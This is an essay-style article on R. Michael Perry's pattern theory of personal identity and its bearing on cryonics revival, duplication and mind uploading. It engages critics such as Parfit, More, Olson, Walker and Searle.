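# R. Michael Perry's pattern theory of personal identity and mind uploading

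## Whether a person can survive as a copy

The pattern theory of identity holds that a person is a kind of information pattern or process, which different physical things can carry. On this view, a living brain carries the pattern now, but another brain or a suitable computer could carry it later, and the same person would then be alive. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held a precursor of this view, that sameness of consciousness, not sameness of substance, makes someone one person over time. The computer scientist R. Michael Perry (1947–2026) argued from the pattern theory that people frozen after death could live again as copies, and that eventually everyone who has ever died could too.

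Perry studied mathematics at the University of Chicago, earned a doctorate in computer science in Colorado in 1984 and worked as a programmer until 1987, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. R. Michael Perry*. He then went to the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, first as a volunteer and from 1989 on the staff. Alcor practises cryonics, which means storing people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Perry looked after these patients for the rest of his life, wrote a history column for *Cryonics* magazine from 1990, and set out his philosophy in a long book, *Forever for All* (2000). In *In Memory of Mike Perry* (2026), his friend Lincoln Cannon recalls that Perry looked forward to retiring so that he could keep working at Alcor unpaid. According to Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*, a vehicle struck Perry in the street in April 2026,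 he died the next morning, and Alcor preserved his brain.

Cryonicists have argued for years over what they call the copy problem, which is whether a revived patient would be the original person or only someone very like them. A future clinic might repair a frozen body and wake it, though if Alcor had kept only the head, the clinic would have to grow or build the rest. It might also assemble a complete duplicate from new atoms, which could return an old patient to youth, or upload the patient, continuing the mind as a running emulation of the brain on a computer. Perry points out in *Contrastive Underdetermination Resolution, with Application to Cryonics Revival* that someone who thinks the original body matters has a reason to pay for whole-body storage, while someone content to return as a copy can choose the cheaper preservation of the head. He thought that no experiment could settle the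 question, but he did not think it trivial, since few people would accept a duty to die so that a good replacement could take over their life.

### Frames of a film

Perry's vocabulary comes partly from Max More, a philosopher and former president of Alcor. More (2014, *Abstract*) writes that his 1995 dissertation "fills out and clarifies" the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. A diachronic self is the whole person over an entire life. A person-stage is the person at one moment, including dormant memories, so an unconscious person still has a person-stage. Perry compares the diachronic self to a film and the person-stage to a single frame.

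Perry calls a later, more developed version of an earlier person-stage a "continuer". An adult is normally a continuer of the person they were a year ago, though not exactly like that person. One stage can have several possible continuers. If someone who spent the afternoon watching football had gone for a walk instead, the walker would have been just as much a continuer of the person who was still deciding. The problem of survival is then to determine what relation between two stages makes them stages of the same person.

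### The physical criterion

Many people would answer that the body, or at least the brain, has to last. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a careful version of this view the physical criterion. It holds that someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if enough of the earlier person's brain continued to exist and is now the later person's brain, without having branched into two. Perry mostly discusses a simpler version, which requires a continuous path from the earlier stage to the later one, with a person present at every moment in between. This version allows extensive repair along the way. Builders can replace every part of a house over the years and it remains the same house, as long as a house stands there throughout. If they demolish it and build an exact replica on the spot, the replica is a different house.

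Perry's first difficulty for this criterion is a building that workmen take apart, store in a warehouse and later reassemble in its original arrangement. For a while there was no building, so the criterion implies that the reassembled one is new, which is hard to believe. Parfit considers a similar case, a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month, and notes a possible answer, that even if the watch stopped existing, its parts did not. Perry replies that relying on the parts only raises further questions. How small are the parts that have to last? Can workmen swap a part for an equivalent one before reassembling the whole? For a person, such swaps must be allowed, because a living body exchanges its molecules all the time.

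He then imagines a patient who wakes after many years in a coma. By then the body has replaced nearly all of its matter, which Perry regards as comparable to substituting a duplicate body while the patient slept. Nobody would say that the patient had died. He next considers a person in cold storage whom some advanced technology takes apart and reassembles, and then one whom it rebuilds from similar but new components, perhaps many years later and from detailed information alone. Perry judges that the original person is alive again in each case.

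The coma case supports less of this than Perry suggests. It shows that a person is not a particular collection of atoms, but defenders of the physical criterion never denied that. The patient's body replaced its matter gradually and stayed alive throughout, whereas the rebuilt person gets all new matter at once, after a period with no body. To treat the two cases alike, Perry must also assume that the speed of replacement makes no difference.

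### Slow and sudden replacement

In his later article, Perry supposes that engineers have made artificial brain cells that do everything natural ones do. Tiny robots install them for eight hours a day while the patient is awake. They replace one cubic centimetre of brain a day, less than 0.1 per cent of the total, and finish in about four years. The patient never feels anything odd, and observers see no change in the patient's behaviour. By the end the brain is entirely artificial, but Perry says many people would accept that the patient is still there, because the change was gradual.

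Now suppose that doctors anaesthetise the patient, make a complete copy, destroy the original while it is still unconscious and wake the copy. Some of the same people would say that the patient has died. (If the doctors wake the original as well, there are two claimants, a complication with its own literature.)

Parfit devised a cleaner test of whether speed can matter, which More takes up in *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (2014). A surgeon performs a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain with a replica of that part. Alternatively, in a single operation, the surgeon removes all the parts before inserting any replicas. Both procedures end with the same new components in the same places and differ only in the order of removals and insertions. If the surgeon uses an anaesthetic both times, the patient's experience is also the same. More agrees that if physical objects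 need an unbroken history, the brain is the same organ after the hundred small operations and a new organ after the single large one. But this difference concerns only the organ's history, and it seems too slight to determine whether the person survives when the brain's abilities and the patient's memories are the same either way.

I take this to be a strong argument against anyone who thinks the slow procedure safe and the sudden one fatal.

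This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks the slow procedure is safe and the sudden one fatal. It is weaker against someone who fears both, because that person can say that slow replacement also kills the patient, but too gradually for anyone to notice. The patient's calm reports over the four years don't refute this, since the copy that wakes from the anaesthetic would give equally calm reports.

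Cryonicists have weaker grounds than most people for objecting that a person cannot survive as a copy. A frozen brain is inactive for decades, however the clinic later revives it, so anyone who counts the repaired original as a survivor already accepts that a person can survive a complete halt in mental life. Everyone has to accept that a person can survive a turnover of matter. The remaining dispute is whether a halt and a change of matter together can destroy a person when neither does so alone. This is logically possible, but Perry denies it because he thinks the body and brain are a means by which the person lives and finds expression, not the person who has the experiences. He concludes that the question should depend on what happens to the mind.

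### Connectedness without continuity

If the mind is what counts, two relations could link an earlier person-stage to a later one. Psychological connectedness, as Perry uses the term, is similarity of memory and character between the two, however the later one came to exist. Psychological continuity is a smooth chain of small mental changes leading from one to the other.

Perry separates them with a case of Parfit's. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides summarise the original as a range of separate operations. A surgeon changes 1 per cent of a person's body and mind, or 2 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent, where the patient who wakes is just like the film star Greta Garbo. Parfit denies that this last patient would be him because, according to Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023), nothing of him is left in body or mind. Changing the body alone, or the mind alone, had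 seemed survivable at every step. So at least one pair of changes is worse together than apart, though this pair removes everything, while a faithful rebuilding leaves the mind as it was.

Perry retells the story as one slow transformation. At every stage there is a person who can answer questions, and halfway through that person has memories from both lives. If the steps are small enough, the change satisfies the simple physical criterion and preserves psychological continuity. Yet the woman at the end believes she is Garbo and has nothing of Parfit's mind. Perry concludes that she is not Parfit, so continuity is not enough for survival and connectedness is necessary.

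Perry goes further and says survival does not require continuity at all. Suppose an exact duplicate of a dead man arises by accident, with no causal link to him. The duplicate has full connectedness with the dead man but no continuity, and for Perry the dead man is alive again. In his view, what a person-stage is, including which past it belongs to, depends on its present parts and how they work, not on how they got there. Perry regards this as an application of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, not by what the system is made of.

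Parfit requires continuity because identity is transitive, meaning that if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Strong connectedness is not transitive. Parfit calls connectedness strong when the number of direct links over a day, such as memories and intentions, is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly everyone's ordinary life. He is strongly connected to himself yesterday, when he was strongly connected to himself the day before, and so on, but he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years ago. He therefore defines continuity as an overlapping chain of strong connections and bases the psychological criterion of identity on it. He also thinks that identity is not what we should care about. According to Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Parfit holds that what matters is a combination of connectedness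 and continuity, with any cause.

"Any cause" leaves it unclear whether there has to be a cause at all. More addresses this question by describing several ways in which the philosopher Francis Bacon, or someone just like him, might appear long after his death. In one, researchers in the year 2330 reconstruct Bacon from the effects he left on the world. In another, beings in the far future create every possible person, and one of them happens to match Bacon. In a third, a man with Bacon's mind appears by a quantum fluke outside Los Angeles City Hall. More accepts only the reconstructed Bacon as the real one, because the first Bacon is the reason he exists and is as he is. A man who steps out of a teleporter in Tokyo passes the same test, as would a cryonics patient whom a clinic rebuilds or uploads from a scan of the preserved brain. More and Perry therefore agree about ordinary cryonics,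 but they disagree about people whose brains have rotted away and whom someone might one day recreate by guesswork.

More's argument for a causal link concerns agency. Persons form intentions, take responsibility and learn from experience, all of which require that their present thoughts affect what they do later. If the first Bacon had no influence on the second, his intentions made no difference to what the second man did. Perry replies with his hypothesis of Unboundedness, that every physically possible finite history happens somewhere. If Bacon had intended something else, another duplicate somewhere would have remembered that intention and been his continuer. On this hypothesis, the match between Bacon's intention and his continuer's memory is not a coincidence, because a matching continuer was bound to exist whatever he intended.

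Perry's reply shows that there would always be a match, but More asked for influence. In Perry's view, all the duplicates exist regardless of what Bacon decides, and Bacon's decision determines only which of them counts as his. Perry also argues that a causal requirement would mean that nobody whose brain has perished could ever return, a conclusion he calls "completely untenable". That explains why he wants to do without the requirement, but it may still be true that they cannot return. Unless we assume Unboundedness, More has the stronger argument.

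### Forgetting and false memory

Connectedness has its own difficulty. Perry points out that, taken strictly, it implies that a person who forgets anything dies, because the stage that was aware of the forgotten thing has no complete continuer. He recalls that he used to study the pattern of cut hair on the floor tiles while waiting in a barber's chair. By the time he left the shop he had forgotten the pattern, but he did not think he had died.

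Perry's solution is to require only part of what is present to the mind at a given moment to survive. He calls a person-stage reduced to this lasting part a q-stage, which might include the chair, the haircut and a general impression of the floor. He then imagines an endless life in which these remnants accumulate in a permanent archive that grows without limit. The ideal self is the being that this life approaches. Memories may come and go in the meantime, provided that in the limit of time remembering prevails over forgetting and truth over falsehood.

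This helps with Parfit's point about logic. If a later q-stage contains what was lasting in an earlier one, and a still later q-stage contains that, then the last contains what was lasting in the first, so Perry doesn't need to appeal to causal history. The major drawback is that whether a woman today is the same person as the girl of thirty years ago now depends on what an infinite future will preserve. If she dies for good, there is no such future, so Perry again needs Unboundedness to supply one elsewhere. It is also unclear how much has to last, since Perry says "an appropriate amount" and leaves the choice largely to each person's values. He admits that the whole move is a rationalization, but thinks it is justified.

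Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt one morning, and he used this to argue against Locke's view that a person's identity extends only as far as their memory. Perry answers that Parfit can reconstruct the event from outside evidence, since he is wearing the shirt and nobody else dressed him, and so reclaim it as part of his own past. Perry also considers a problem about extreme age, which he takes from the philosopher Austin Duncan-Jones. Somebody a million years old would have 20,000 periods of fifty years to look back on, and might recall the first so seldom that it played no real part in their life. Perry regards this as a matter of attitude, which lasting respect for one's earlier selves could correct.

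False memories are harder for Perry to account for, since he has given up the usual test of whether a memory was caused in the right way by the experience. Parfit describes a climber who seems to remember the shout he heard just before a fall knocked him unconscious. The shout was real, but the climber has the memory only because a companion told him about it later. Parfit says this is not a genuine memory, because it does not depend on the experience in the right way. Perry cannot say this if only likeness counts. He says instead that, given Unboundedness, nearly everything anyone remembers did happen somewhere. A woman who wrongly believes that her father abused her has a memory that is true of a man in some other universe, and not of her father. Perry says that, faced with good evidence, she would naturally give the memory up and think better of her father. That is sensible advice, but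 it depends entirely on the evidence, and the other universe does not help her decide.

Parfit reports a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams that raises a deeper objection. A surgeon tells a prisoner that he will be in pain, and that during the pain the surgeon will replace his memories and character with Napoleon's. Most people in the prisoner's place would still fear the pain and expect to feel it to the end, which suggests that they do not expect to stop existing when their memories go. Under Perry's rule, however, the person in pain at the end is a continuer of Napoleon, not of the prisoner. Parfit responds that a similar argument, with gradual changes to the body instead of the mind, counts equally against the physical criterion, so the fear cannot be a reliable guide. This response weakens the objection but does not remove it. An archive of lasting memories does not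 answer the objection either, because the prisoner's fear never depended on what he would remember.

### How faithful a copy must be

Perry requires a copy to resemble the original in all important psychological respects, but not to match it atom for atom. To make one, a clinic would need what he calls identity-critical information, either read directly from the preserved brain or accurately inferred from it. While explaining how rarely chance would produce a particular person, he estimates that an ordinary human contains about 10<sup>18</sup> bits of information. He gives no figure for how much of this a copy could lack.

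A single figure for the degree of connectedness might not be much use. As More points out, a later stage that keeps half of an earlier one's characteristics may have nothing else, like a patient with severe brain damage, or may have added about as much again. The surviving half may also be a tiny fraction of a far richer mind, as it would be for someone who had lived for centuries. Most people would much rather have the long life than the brain damage, although the degree of connectedness is the same by this measure. Perry's notion of a continuer as a more developed version can accommodate this preference, because a copy that remembers everything and has learned more is still a continuer, while one that has lost half its memories is at best an incomplete one.

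Perry allows guesswork when much of a person's memory has been lost. He imagines a woman, Anna, whose stroke has wiped out many memories that no record preserves. Future doctors could fill the gaps with invented details that fit what they know about her. Given Unboundedness, some Anna really had the life they invent, so Perry accepts the restored woman as authentic. He concedes that something is still lost, because the new memories have no link to the history of this world. He would treat a badly preserved cryonics patient the same way, and he thinks a revival is better the less guesswork it involves.

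No one yet knows how much guesswork reviving cryonics patients would require. McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American physicians how likely preservation under ideal conditions is to keep enough of the brain's information for a future revival. The median answer was 25.5 per cent. These are opinions about a procedure that nobody has yet reversed. They also assume ideal conditions, which a patient who dies suddenly, as Perry did, is unlikely to get.

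## When duplicates are one person and when they are two

If a clinic can make one faithful copy of a patient, it can also make several, or wake the original beside the copy. In *Forever for All*, Perry (2000) proposes a principle he calls Interchangeability for counting the people in such cases. An instantiation is a particular physical thing, such as a brain or computer, that is running a person. Under this principle, two instantiations are one person as long as their conscious experience is the same, and they become two people as soon as it differs.

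The comparison covers each conscious life from its beginning up to the present. Two strangers might have the same experience for a second, and Perry says they then share a "subperson" until, for example, one remembers having owned a dog and the other remembers never having had one. Differences that neither instantiation notices do not count. The two may be made of different atoms, have different coins in their pockets, and run at different speeds or centuries apart. Perry compares such instantiations to several radios playing one programme.

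### Two hats

Perry imagines two doubles who each learn that one of them is wearing a red hat and the other a blue hat. They can still be one person, as long as neither finds out the colour of their own hat.

To see what the rule implies, suppose a woman called Ruth arrives at a clinic at nine o'clock. At ten, while she is under anaesthetic, the staff make an exact duplicate of her, put a red hat on one body and a blue hat on the other, and lay them in identical rooms. Both wake at eleven and have exactly the same thoughts and sensations. At half past eleven, a recording tells each about the two hats. At noon, a mirror swings down in each room, and each woman sees her own hat.

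Under Perry's rule, Ruth is one person at nine. She is still one person at half past eleven, though she has two bodies by then, because both hear the same words from the recording. The mirrors divide her into two women at noon, each a continuer of the Ruth who arrived that morning.

Suppose someone destroys a body. At nine there is only one, so Ruth is dead unless another instantiation of her exists or someone later makes one. At half past eleven she lives on in the other body. If the body destroyed at five past twelve is that of the woman in the blue hat, a person has ended, because nobody else in the clinic has had her last five minutes of experience. Perry gives only the verdict for half past eleven; the other two are inferences from his rule.

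The last of these deaths is awkward for Perry because he thinks people survive the loss of trivial memories, such as his own memory of the barber's floor. The woman in the red hat has everything her double had except those five minutes. Under Perry's rule for counting people, even the smallest difference makes them two people, although under his rule for survival over time a person can survive small differences. So a person ended at five past twelve, but perhaps almost nothing that mattered about her was lost. If the two women had lived apart for ten years, the death would be a serious loss under both rules.

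Perry thinks that people divide like this all the time. If Unboundedness is true and every possible history happens somewhere, a man who does not know whether his neighbour once had a dog has instantiations both in worlds where she did and in worlds where she did not. He is one person across all of them until he asks, and her answer divides him. Perry reasons the same way about a coin that has landed but nobody has seen. The chance of heads is still a half, he says, because half of the observer's instantiations are in worlds where the coin came up heads. When the observer looks, a group of instantiations that were alike becomes two groups, much as one species can become two, without anything new having to come into existence.

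### Whether duplicate consciousness is shared consciousness

Perry bases his argument for Interchangeability on reductionism about persons, the view that a person's existence consists only in facts about bodies, brains and experiences. If two brains have exactly the same experience, nothing in that experience distinguishes one person from another. Perry says that for there to be two people, the difference would have to depend on a "further fact", such as a soul. Since reductionists reject such facts, he concludes that a duplicate consciousness is a shared consciousness.

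The obvious reply is that the two brains are in different rooms. A reductionist can use this ordinary physical fact to count two streams of experience without mentioning souls, just as anyone would count two fires that burned in exactly the same way. Perry agrees that there are two bodies. He also describes a rival materialist theory, on which mental states are brain states, and says the duplicates would be separate individuals under it. He rejects this theory as too restrictive, but it shows that a reductionist does not have to accept Interchangeability. His treatment of the coin creates a further difficulty because it relies on the proportion of instantiations in each kind of world, so the number of instantiations is a real fact in his own system.

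Perry's better defence starts from the person's point of view. At half past eleven Ruth cannot tell which of the two bodies is hers, so it is reasonable for her to identify with both. Perry connects this with the Identity of Indiscernibles, which he credits to the seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Leibniz. Under this principle, things with no intrinsic difference are one thing. In Perry's variant, things that an observer does not distinguish are the same thing for that observer. He then softens "are" to "ought to be considered", because an observer could consistently refuse to consider them the same.

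Even Leibniz's principle is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* distinguishes qualitative identity, or exact resemblance, from numerical identity, or being one and the same thing, and notes that philosophers disagree about whether two things could share all their qualities. Adams (1979), in *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, leans towards "thisness", a basic fact about being a particular thing that does not reduce to its qualities. Perry's critic does not need this controversial claim, since the two bodies differ in location. Ruth's inability to tell the difference does not settle how many people there are either, just as a man who meets identical twins on different days and takes them for one woman has still met two people.

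In his later article, Perry assumes shared consciousness instead of trying to derive it from reductionism, as he did before. He justifies the assumption by arguing that nobody could disprove it and that it has desirable consequences. Treating it as an assumption seems more accurate to me.

### Identical gas molecules

Perry also borrows a parallel with physics from Frank Tipler's book *The Physics of Immortality*. Two chambers each hold a cubic metre of gas at room temperature and atmospheric pressure. If one holds oxygen and the other carbon dioxide, opening a channel between them lets the gases mix, which can supply enough energy to light a 40-watt bulb for an hour. If both hold oxygen, molecules still move between the chambers, but this makes no energy available. If it did, an engineer could use it to build a perpetual motion machine. Tipler concludes that systems in the same quantum state,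 the most complete description physics can give, are the same system even when they seem to be in two places.

Perry accepts this but does not base his claim about persons on it. Even two grains of dust are very unlikely to share a quantum state, so such a strict rule would almost never apply to people. The rule also concerns what an outside observer could detect, whereas Interchangeability concerns what the person experiences, which could be the same even if the atoms differed. Perry adds that his view would hold even if the molecules were exactly alike but still distinct. This is a sensible precaution, because the gas example shows only that swapping identical molecules makes no difference. Physicists still have to count the molecules, since the pressure of a gas depends on how many it contains.

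### The branching objection

Perry's critics object that if the woman in the red hat and the woman in the blue hat are both Ruth, they must be the same woman, yet after noon one sees red and the other sees blue. The philosopher Olson presses this objection against uploading in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*. If technicians copy a brain scan to two computers, the resulting people cannot both be the original, and nothing could make one of them the original and not the other. Each copy is made in the same way as a single upload would be, so Olson argues that a single upload could not move a person to a computer either.

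Many philosophers respond by adding the condition that a person survives as someone psychologically continuous with them only if there is no rival. Olson finds this arbitrary. It implies that a scan would kill you if somebody used it to make a duplicate, even if the scan left your body unharmed. This could be happening now without anyone noticing. Defenders can make an exception when the original body survives, but then they rely on the bodily continuity they had called unnecessary.

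The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a related answer, that a person survives as their closest continuer, provided it is close enough. In this theory, a surviving original is normally a closer continuer than a copy. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, points out that the theory gives no way to choose among a thousand replicas that wake at the same instant in identical rooms. Perry drops the requirement of a single closest continuer. He also requires only connectedness for something to count as a continuer, whereas Nozick gives weight to physical or psychological continuity.

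Perry answers the branching objection by distinguishing being a continuer from being numerically identical. One person-stage can have several continuers, so there is no contradiction in saying that the two women after noon are both continuers of the same earlier stage without being each other. Perry says that a person with several duplicates has divided, not died, and that a surviving original has no special standing among them if the copies are faithful.

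This leaves open who was there at nine o'clock. If a person is the whole diachronic self, then the two women's lives are two different wholes with the same beginning. Olson describes a theory on which there were two people all along, who shared their early stages as two railway lines can share a stretch of track. Perry speaks of one person who divides, which is more natural, but he then has to explain how one whole life became two. Baber defends a more radical solution, the stage theory, on which a person is an instantaneous stage. Branching then has no identity over time to disrupt, but strictly speaking nobody lasts from one moment to the next.

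Olson also doubts whether a copy preserves what people care about. He imagines kidnappers who will scan his brain without damaging it, create a computer person from the scan, and then torture one of the two. They let him choose which one in advance. Even if he were completely selfish, he says, he would much rather they tortured the computer person. Perry's view implies that he should be indifferent, since both would be his continuers. Many people would probably share Olson's preference, and Perry has to regard it as a mistake. But Olson admits he is not very confident in this preference as a guide to his own interests. It also would not help either Ruth at half past eleven, when neither could tell whether hers was the original body.

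### Books, paintings and people

Perry holds that persons are "types", while their instantiations are "tokens". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* describes a type as a general sort of thing and its tokens as its particular concrete instances. Walker illustrates the distinction with an example from the philosopher Charles Peirce. A page may contain twenty tokens of the word "the", but English has only one such word.

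Walker uses the type-token distinction to answer the branching objection, which says that replicas are not numerically identical to one another and that survival requires numerical identity. He tries the same argument on *Hamlet*. If the argument is about tokens, survival does not require identity, since the play survives even though the manuscript in Shakespeare's hand is lost. If it is about types, the copies are not distinct, since two people with different copies are reading the same play. Walker thinks the argument fails for persons too, because an objector who insists on treating them as tokens assumes the point in dispute. But a defender who insists on treating them as types has the same problem, since *Hamlet* shows only that some things survive as types, and it remains to be shown that people do.

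Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could preserve a person only if persons are abstract, as novels are. He uses the example of a fax machine, which sends only information. The original sheet stays where it is, and a printer at the other end marks a new one. Scanning can preserve a novel in this way, but it preserves only an image of a painting. Goldwater takes no position on whether persons are abstract, but he argues that the leading theories of identity, including Locke's, treat them as concrete particulars and so cannot support uploading. Perry meets Goldwater's condition by making persons patterns, but he then has to defend the idea that a person is abstract.

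Olson thinks nobody can defend the view that a person is a pattern. He grants that it would solve the branching problem, along with another that he illustrates with two philosophical societies. The British society wants to use a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain to create a mere replica, so that their questions will not distress the real man. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. If Wittgenstein is a pattern, both societies would get Wittgenstein, so there is no difference to explain. Olson objects that patterns do not do anything. When someone moves chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a different pattern, but the square does not become a circle. People do change, since they wake, sleep and think, so Olson concludes that a person could at most be an instance of a pattern. In his view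 a person is a material thing, probably an animal, and so cannot be sent by telegraph.

Perry calls persons "evolving" patterns, and he could reply that a pattern can extend through time, as a symphony does with its loud and quiet passages. This explains change better than thought. A symphony makes sound only when performed, and if a person thinks only in their instantiations, two things are thinking at half past eleven. Perry could still classify them as one person, but he would have to stop claiming that they literally share a consciousness. The comparison with *Hamlet* also stops helping him at noon, when he begins to count two people and must rely on the claim that each is a continuer of Ruth.

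Walker thinks that both types and tokens matter. He imagines aliens who warn you that you will have a severe stroke within twelve hours and offer to replace you with a healthy replica. Only one of the two bodies can survive. Most people he has asked would choose the replica, which suggests that they care more about their memories and character than about their particular body. Walker still thinks that losing the token is a real loss, and that an original who survives beside a replica has the stronger claim to be the person. His view fits common reactions better than Perry's does, but he does not say how much the token is worth, so his view gives little guidance when the benefit of copying is moderate.

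### Punishing a replica

Perry reports an objection from the philosopher Antony Flew, who argued that punishing a replica on Judgment Day for a dead man's sins would be as unfair as punishing one identical twin for what the other did. Perry replies that identical twins are not nearly similar enough to count as replicas. He adds that copyright law treats a sufficiently exact copy as equivalent to the original, and that courts try people for crimes committed decades earlier, when their bodies were made largely of different matter.

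The reply about twins is sound, but the comparison with copyright assumes that a person is like a work, which is the point in dispute. Flew's objection also assumes its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* notes that it seems we may hold someone responsible for an act only if they are the person who did it, and if Perry is right, the replica is that person.

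Walker offers a practical reason to side with Perry. If the law treated every replica as a new person, a murderer who believed in survival by copying could kill a rival, step into a replicator and emerge innocent. This is a good reason to hold deliberate copies responsible, but it does not apply to a duplicate who arises by accident with a dead murderer's memories. Perry would have to count that duplicate as the murderer too. If a murderer is copied twice, Perry's view counts both copies as continuers of the killer, but it does not settle whether each should serve the full sentence.

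### The null observer

Interchangeability has a strange consequence for unconscious people. If two instantiations with the same experience are one person, then two people under anaesthetic in different hospitals seem to be one person, because neither is experiencing anything. Perry accepts a version of this. He says that a "null observer" is active in every unconscious person, and that all null observers are one.

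Perry can avoid the conclusion that the two patients are the same person. The null observer is only a subperson, like the momentary experience that two strangers might share. Since he compares whole conscious histories, patients who led different lives before the anaesthetic remain different people.

Comparing conscious histories does not work for copies that have never been awake. Suppose a clinic builds duplicates of two dead patients and has not yet woken either. Neither duplicate has had any experience, but their brains store different memories and they will wake as different people. To tell them apart, Perry has to appeal to his definition of a person-stage, which includes dormant memories. So even on his own theory, experience alone is not enough to determine how many people there are.

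## Whether a computer could run the same person

Perry's rule for duplicates applies to computers only if a computer can have the same conscious experience as a brain. To argue that it can, he combined functionalism, which defines mental states by their role, with a claim from physics that everything a human being does is a kind of computation.

### The person as a program

Perry describes the role of a mental state much as an engineer would describe a machine. A person in a given state takes in input from the surroundings, behaves in some way and moves into another state. Two states are the same if they lead to equivalent behaviour and equivalent next states in all relevant surroundings, with equivalence judged by the effect on the person's conscious experience.

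It follows that many physical states can produce the same mental state. Two brains might differ in the positions of many atoms and still have the same thought. But a single physical state cannot produce two different mental states. Since only the role matters, silicon parts could play it as well as living cells can.

Perry treats the mind as an abstract mechanism and a brain as one physical example of it. In his account, the mind runs the person roughly as a computer runs a program. Dreamless sleep pauses the program, which can restart because the stored information is still there.

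Perry thinks this account applies to feelings too. In his view, they evolved as shortcuts, so that a hungry animal eats without working out its metabolic needs. He attributes rudimentary feelings even to a robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low.

A low battery plays part of the role of hunger, but a critic will ask whether the robot feels anything. We cannot use Perry's definition to decide this, because it compares states by their effect on conscious experience. To apply it to a robot, we would already have to know that the robot has experiences.

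### Counting the states of a human being

Perry argues that, according to quantum mechanics, anything of limited size and energy has a finite number of distinguishable states. Over a limited time it is therefore a finite state machine, a device whose next state and output depend only on its present state and input. Using limits named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, he calculates that a human has at most about 10<sup>10<sup>45</sup></sup> possible states (a 1 followed by 10<sup>45</sup> zeros) and passes through at most about 4 × 10<sup>53</sup> of them a second.

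A general-purpose computer with enough time and storage can emulate any finite state machine. Perry says that even a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape, could emulate a human life in this way. The machine might need far more time and material than the known universe contains, but he is concerned only with what is possible in principle. Chance events need not prevent this, because the emulation would only have to follow a course that an exact physical duplicate might have followed, not necessarily the one the original took.

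These bounds are of little use for estimating how powerful a practical emulation would have to be. Specifying one state out of so many would take about 3 × 10<sup>45</sup> bits, far more than the roughly 10<sup>18</sup> that Perry attributes to an ordinary human. He calls the bounds "very generous" and expects the real numbers to be much smaller.

If quantum mechanics is correct, the bounds support his claim that a finite record could describe a person. They give weaker support to his claim that all change happens in sudden jumps and that nothing between the jumps matters, because a system could change smoothly and still pass through only a limited number of distinguishable states each second. Perry also admits that relativity treats space and time as continuous and that physicists have not reconciled it with quantum mechanics. Whether change is smooth or sudden may not matter much for uploading,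 since a computer can approximate smooth change very closely.

A larger problem is that simulating a brain may not produce consciousness. Perry argues that a simulation accurate down to the quantum level would inevitably capture everything at higher levels, including feelings. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) notes that a simulated computer really is a computer, but a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Perry's argument works only if consciousness is like computing in this respect rather than like wetness, and counting physical states cannot show that it is.

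### Rebuilding a body or running a program

Perry did not think that every kind of revival depended on strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have real understanding and feeling. If a clinic used a digital record only as a blueprint for building a new body and brain, atom by atom, then whatever made the original brain conscious, computation or not, should make the new one conscious too.

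An upload has no such safeguard. If strong AI is false, a program might talk like the patient, remember the patient's childhood and feel nothing. Perry adopted strong AI as a working hypothesis, partly because it would make resurrection easier. If all possible experiences are behaviours of finite state machines, a computer could in principle list them all and so recreate everyone who has ever lived. This explains why he hoped strong AI was true, but it is not evidence for it.

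Perry also offers an argument based on memory. A preserved brain contains a finite record of the person, and a sufficiently detailed simulation of their life could produce the same record by purely digital means. If consciousness also had a non-digital part, that part would be missing from the record, so nobody could remember having had it. At best it would be present for a moment and then vanish. Perry finds it hard to see how such a part would differ from a mystical soul and concludes that we can arguably discount it, though he does not regard the argument as conclusive.

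Perry's argument assumes that the simulation would end with the same record as the living brain. If the non-digital part affected what the brain did, a simulation without it might go differently and end with different memories. The argument therefore works only against a non-digital part that has no effect on what the brain does.

Even then, an experience that leaves no memory may still matter while it lasts. If a patient is in agony during an operation and a drug then erases all memory of it, the patient still suffered. Perry's argument shows at most that personal identity over time does not depend on a non-digital part of consciousness, but it does not show that an upload without that part would feel anything. This should worry Perry, because he says elsewhere that information preserves a person's identity but that being alive also requires conscious activity.

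### George and the Chinese room

The best-known argument against strong AI comes from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a set of rules. People outside pass notes in Chinese under the door, and the man follows the rules to copy out sensible replies. They conclude that the person inside understands Chinese, but he doesn't know what any of the notes mean. Searle argues that a computer doesn't understand either, because it too only follows rules.

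Perry replies that one man working by hand might take eons to answer a note, so he imagines a billion clerks, linked electronically, who together produce a reply in one day. None of them knows Chinese, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain does, but Perry says the system as a whole could understand it. He then replaces the clerks with one immortal man, George, who does the work of a different clerk each day. George needs a billion days, or about 2.7 million years, to finish one reply, and he never learns a word of Chinese. Perry says the system still understands Chinese, and that Searle was wrong to look for that understanding in the man.

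This is a good answer to Searle's inference from the man to the whole system, but it does not establish that the system understands. Someone who doubts that a billion clerks could together have a thought will not be persuaded by replacing the clerks with George. Searle had also anticipated replies of this kind, and said the man could memorise the rules, so that there would be nothing in the system except him.

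Perry can answer this with his distinction between an emulator and the person it emulates. Suppose George's rules reproduce, down to the quantum level, the brain of a particular woman who speaks Chinese. Perry says there would then be two conscious people in the room, neither aware of the other, although George's work would keep her going. The same could be true if George had memorised the rules. Unlike the original, this version gives a reason to expect understanding, because everything in the woman's brain has a counterpart in George's work. But it assumes that such counterparts are enough, which Searle denies.

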